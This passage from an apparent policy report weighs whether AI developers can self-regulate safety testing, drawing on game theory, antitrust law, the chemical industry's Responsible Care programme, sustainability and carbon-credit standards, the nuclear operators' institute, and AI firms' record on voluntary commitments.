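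Because developers release models repeatedly, two firms might also sustain testing without a regulator if each tests for as long as the other does. A firm that skipped once would gain 0.5 now and lose 1 in every later round, so it would lose overall if it values the next round more than a third as much as the present one. But this works only if each firm can see whether the other tested. It also fails if a firm thinks its next model could decide who leads the industry, since it would then care much less about later rounds.

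Real firms also have unequal stakes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) suggests that a company like Du Pont depended so heavily on the chemical industry's reputation that it would join a collective programme even if others free-rode. Similarly, if the trust from Google's own tests were worth 2.5 to Google, it would test regardless, and smaller rivals would benefit without testing. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists two problems besides free riding. Firms with something to hide may join a programme to disguise it (adverse selection), and members may do less once they have joined (moral hazard).

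The game includes only the two firms. A catastrophe would mostly harm other people, so even the amount of testing that is best for both developers could be too little for the public.

### What could supply the penalty

Without a regulator, customers could press developers to comply by refusing to buy from any that skip safety evaluations, but they have little reason to do so when the danger is to other people.

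Governments also buy AI, and they are supposed to care about people outside the transaction. A purchasing rule that required full test results would give developers a financial reason to test if they valued the contracts enough. But public contracts may be a small part of many developers' revenue. A company that earned 5% of its income from them might accept losing them to release a model two months before its rivals. A government may also hesitate to drop a supplier its own agencies depend on.

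Insurers can charge developers more to cover a badly tested model. This works best where insurers have many past claims to learn from, as they do for data breaches. Nobody has a claims record for AI catastrophes, so an insurer would have to guess the premium or exclude the risk, and an exclusion gives the developer no price signal.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Suppose a $20 million test would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the test is worthwhile for society. But a company with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $10 million and it expects to save money by skipping the test. Liability therefore deters moderate harms better than the worst ones, and even for moderate harms, victims have to prove what caused the damage.

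An industry body can expel a member, but expulsion hurts only if members get something that outsiders can't, such as a certificate that large customers insist on. Nash, writing about codes of conduct in American trade associations, points out that companies can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. In the game, an expelled developer would still collect its payoff of 1.5 whenever the other firm tested. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would therefore have to create a benefit that only members receive.

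Andrew King, one of the two researchers who studied the chemical industry, later drew general lessons in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. In his view, effective programmes evaluate compliance impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for writing new rules. They also discipline members through pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of regulation, so on his account an industry body needs outside help to penalise members who don't comply.

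### What competition law allows

Another difficulty for a body run by competitors is that an agreement to punish a rival can be illegal. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry association can use against its members.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

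American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the subscribers have to show there was an agreement. Similar public statements seem weak evidence by themselves, since several executives could independently think AI is moving too fast.

A pact to delay new models would be much riskier under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against its members competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, and said such arguments belonged with Congress. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

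Agreements on test methods carry less antitrust risk, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. A 2004 law confirms this approach for standards bodies and limits the damages against those that notify the government, but it doesn't protect the companies taking part. A developer that agrees to publish its results for each attempt on ExploitBench can still release its model whenever it likes. Under OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity, however, developers would agree not to build a more capable model until they met a safety goal.

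Companies can still break antitrust law when they set technical standards. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, which a rival sold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the association's role in writing safety codes didn't shield the companies from an antitrust claim. ISEAL's rule against letting any one group control a vote would make this tactic harder and give an AI standards body useful legal protection.

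A European case illustrates the opposite danger, that firms agree not to exceed a shared standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers could probably agree to give a model at least five attempts at each task, but they should not agree to stop at five.

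The line is less clear for danger thresholds. Two developers could adopt the same definition of critical hacking ability and each decide alone what to do if a model reached it. If they also promised each other not to release such a model, the agreement would restrict supply, and they would probably want a government to order or approve it.

The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems enough for common test methods and incident reports, but a coordinated slowdown would need more. The guidance could list the information that developers may exchange and advise them to let independent staff decide on penalties.

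### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how far a company should cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

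King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 plants that had to report their toxic releases to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of that size in the same line of business. They then compared the progress of members and non-members.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, which is consistent with adverse selection. Members improved no faster than non-members. In some of the models they improved more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace, possibly because the programme drew public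 attention to firms that hadn't joined.

The study is limited because its models explained little of the variation in how fast firms improved, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme. Estimates for almost 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. An accident can shut a plant and injure its staff, so a company has its own reasons to prevent one, whereas neighbours suffer much of the harm from routine pollution. If AI developers behave similarly, they will work harder on failures that annoy customers than on misuse that harms outsiders.

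From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by third parties. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other plants before and after this change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents, though accidents are rare enough that such a study could miss a modest improvement.

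These results are a reason not to rely on audits alone. If a code lets a company decide how much it pollutes, an auditor can confirm that the company has a system for managing pollution even if its emissions haven't fallen. A check on whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework could fail in the same way.

The association, now the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, it's impossible to tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

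Like chemical companies, AI developers share a reputation, so a disaster at one would damage them all. There are far fewer frontier developers, however, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because federal law made both report the same chemicals. The more worrying difference is that researchers have no equivalent record of what AI developers' models do, so they might take much longer to discover that a voluntary AI programme had failed.

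### Sustainability schemes with good procedures

Organisations that write sustainability standards also vary widely in how well they follow good practice. *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance* (van der Ven, 2015) scored 123 organisations that run ecolabels on 38 recommended practices, including consulting interested parties, monitoring environmental impact and publishing standards online. The practices came from ten guidelines, including ISEAL's codes and ISO standards. An organisation that followed every applicable practice would score 1.

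Scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.97. The Forest Stewardship Council came first, and the Marine Stewardship Council was third with 0.92. Organisations scored higher on average if an environmental group had founded or funded them, if they were nonprofits, or if their labels appeared in many countries. Private organisations scored lower than public ones, other things being equal. Competition between labels made no clear difference to scores.

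Industry funding made no significant difference to the overall score, which surprised van der Ven. But organisations funded by industry from the start did worse at bringing in experts and rigorously checking compliance. Outsiders judging an AI standards body funded by developers should therefore look closely at its technical staff and auditors, even if it consults openly.

These are correlations from a single year, so they can't show that an environmental group's involvement caused better practice. The scores also come largely from the organisations' own public documents. Van der Ven warns that two labels could follow the recommended procedures equally well while one had a much weaker standard. That problem would be worse in AI, where writing a good test is still difficult.

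MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is much harsher. It examines 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil society groups set standards together, and concludes that they have failed to protect human rights. The 40 include four of van der Ven's five highest scorers, among them the Forest and Marine Stewardship Councils. The two assessments are compatible because van der Ven scored procedures, while MSI Integrity asked whether people were any safer. MSI Integrity's conclusions also concern the field as a whole and may not apply equally to every initiative.

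MSI Integrity found that most of the initiatives it reviewed did not require unannounced audits. Only half of those that monitored compliance published the reports online. Eighteen could discipline members, but only 11 listed the members they had suspended or expelled. Of the 20 oldest initiatives, only five had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect. Many treated the number of factories audited or countries covered as a measure of impact. AI developers could easily make the same mistake with the number of evaluations they run.

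Bennett Freeman, who helped create or govern four of these initiatives, replied in the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that they were meant to supplement governments, not replace them. He accepted that all four had weaknesses, but argued that it is hard to demonstrate violations that never happened. The Ethical Trading Initiative, another of the 40, acknowledged many of the challenges and said it wanted to demonstrate its impact better. It also objected that the label covers very different organisations.

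Freeman's point about violations that never happened applies even more strongly to AI catastrophes. But it doesn't excuse an initiative from publishing its audits or naming the members it has expelled, since neither requires measuring impact. Freeman and MSI Integrity both want public regulation alongside voluntary schemes, and MSI Integrity thinks the existence of a voluntary scheme should alert governments to a gap in the law.

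The best evidence on final results comes from farming. Oya, Schaefer and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of certification schemes for agricultural production on socio-economic outcomes*, reviewed 43 quantitative studies from low- and middle-income countries. They converted the results to a common scale and pooled them:

| Outcome | Difference for certified producers | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the crop | 14% higher | 4% to 24% higher |
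| Income from the crop | 11% higher | 2% to 20% higher |
| Wages of hired workers | 13% lower | 3% to 22% lower |
| Household income | 6% higher | 3% lower to 16% higher |
| Children's schooling | 6% more | 0% to 12% more |

Certified farmers got better prices, but it isn't clear whether their households ended up better off, and their hired workers seem to have earned less than workers on other farms. None of the 43 studies was a randomised trial, many had a high risk of bias, and each average rests on only four to ten of them. Over half the studies in the wider review, which also covered qualitative research, concerned Fairtrade. Even so, the results are a warning that a scheme can improve the first result in its theory of change without achieving the last, and that some of the people it is meant to help may gain nothing.

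An AI scheme might likewise produce fuller system cards and stronger refusals without reducing the number of cyberattacks. Its effects would be harder to measure than those of farm certification, where researchers can ask households what they earn and compare certified farms with similar uncertified ones nearby. There are too few frontier developers to provide a good comparison group, and if all of them joined at once, there would be no developers outside the scheme to compare them with.

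### A meta-standard for carbon credits

A more recent meta-standard, for carbon credits, goes further than ISEAL in judging methods. Companies can buy these credits to offset their emissions, and each credit stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed or avoided. Programmes such as Verra and Gold Standard write the rules for these projects. In 2023 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market published principles for the programmes to meet. The council first assesses how a programme is run, then the methods the programme uses to calculate credits. A credit can carry the council's label only if both pass.

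In August 2024 the council refused its label to credits calculated by eight existing methods for renewable energy. It decided that the methods didn't test strictly enough whether projects would have gone ahead without money from credits. Around 236 million unused credits, about a third of the market, had been calculated by those methods.

An AI body could copy this second step. It could approve a developer's general procedures and still reject one of its tests, for example because the best models had saturated it or the scoring rule hid real differences. That would address the ISEAL Code's main weakness as a basis for comparing models.

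The council has an advantage that an AI body would lack. A carbon credit is worth little except as evidence that somebody cut emissions, so doubts about the method directly reduce its value. An AI model can still write software even if its developer used a poor biology test. The council's judgement could also be wrong, and approved credits could still overstate what a project achieved.

### The nuclear operators' institute

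The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced staff to inspect its members' plants. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

INPO had a government regulator behind it. It twice chose to show its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which then inspected the plant and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The plants' insurer also considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a bad inspection can cost an operator money even if the regulator never hears of it.

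In the game's terms, INPO made skipping easier to detect and the NRC supplied a penalty far above 0.5. The operators could hardly have threatened to close one another's plants. The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors also took place under a regulator that could close a factory, so it is hard to cite either case as evidence for purely voluntary rules.

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, and an accident at one would hurt them all. But regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear operators, so they could share what they learned without helping a rival take their customers. AI developers have less freedom to share, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed. Nuclear inspectors also knew far more about how reactors fail than anyone yet knows about how frontier models might.

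The EU's AI Office is the closest equivalent to the NRC for AI, since it can run its own evaluations and restrict a model's sale in Europe. An industry body's charter could require it to send the AI Office any serious finding that a member refused to act on. A referral couldn't halt training in California, but few developers would want to lose the European market. The arrangement could also make members less candid with the body's inspectors, a problem INPO must have faced too. INPO's restraint suggests a sensible compromise, in which the body keeps most findings private and calls in the regulator only when a member won't fix the problem.

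### How well AI companies have kept their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

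OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was about half of the available points. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company with that score may have had good security without disclosing it. Companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defences in detail, but they have little reason to spend money on keeping a promise that nobody outside can check. An outside evaluator could inspect the defences and publish only whether they met a stated level, much as STREAM gives credit when an independent body confirms a sensitive detail.

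A second set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, had a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. In March 2025, METR counted published policies from 12 of the 20. That is fairly good for a promise with no penalty, and some of those companies might never have written a framework without it. But a company could keep the promise with a vague document, because the Seoul text let each developer set its own thresholds.

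Companies also disagree with their critics about what they promised. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short report on the model and its tests, about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first version experimental and maintained that it was keeping its promises. A common rule defining when a model counts as released would have settled the dispute.

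Promises about what happens inside a company are the hardest to check. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling very capable AI and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI had already dissolved the team when Fortune reported the following May, citing people familiar with the work, that it had never received close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The shortfall became public only because these people spoke to a journalist.

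These cases suggest that companies keep a promise more often when they have promised a specific document by a specific date. The White House accord of September 2026 therefore has a reasonable chance of producing its first results, because anyone can check on 1 January 2027 whether each company has named an outside auditor. It will be much harder to check whether the auditor saw the evidence that mattered, or whether the company changed anything after an unfavourable report.
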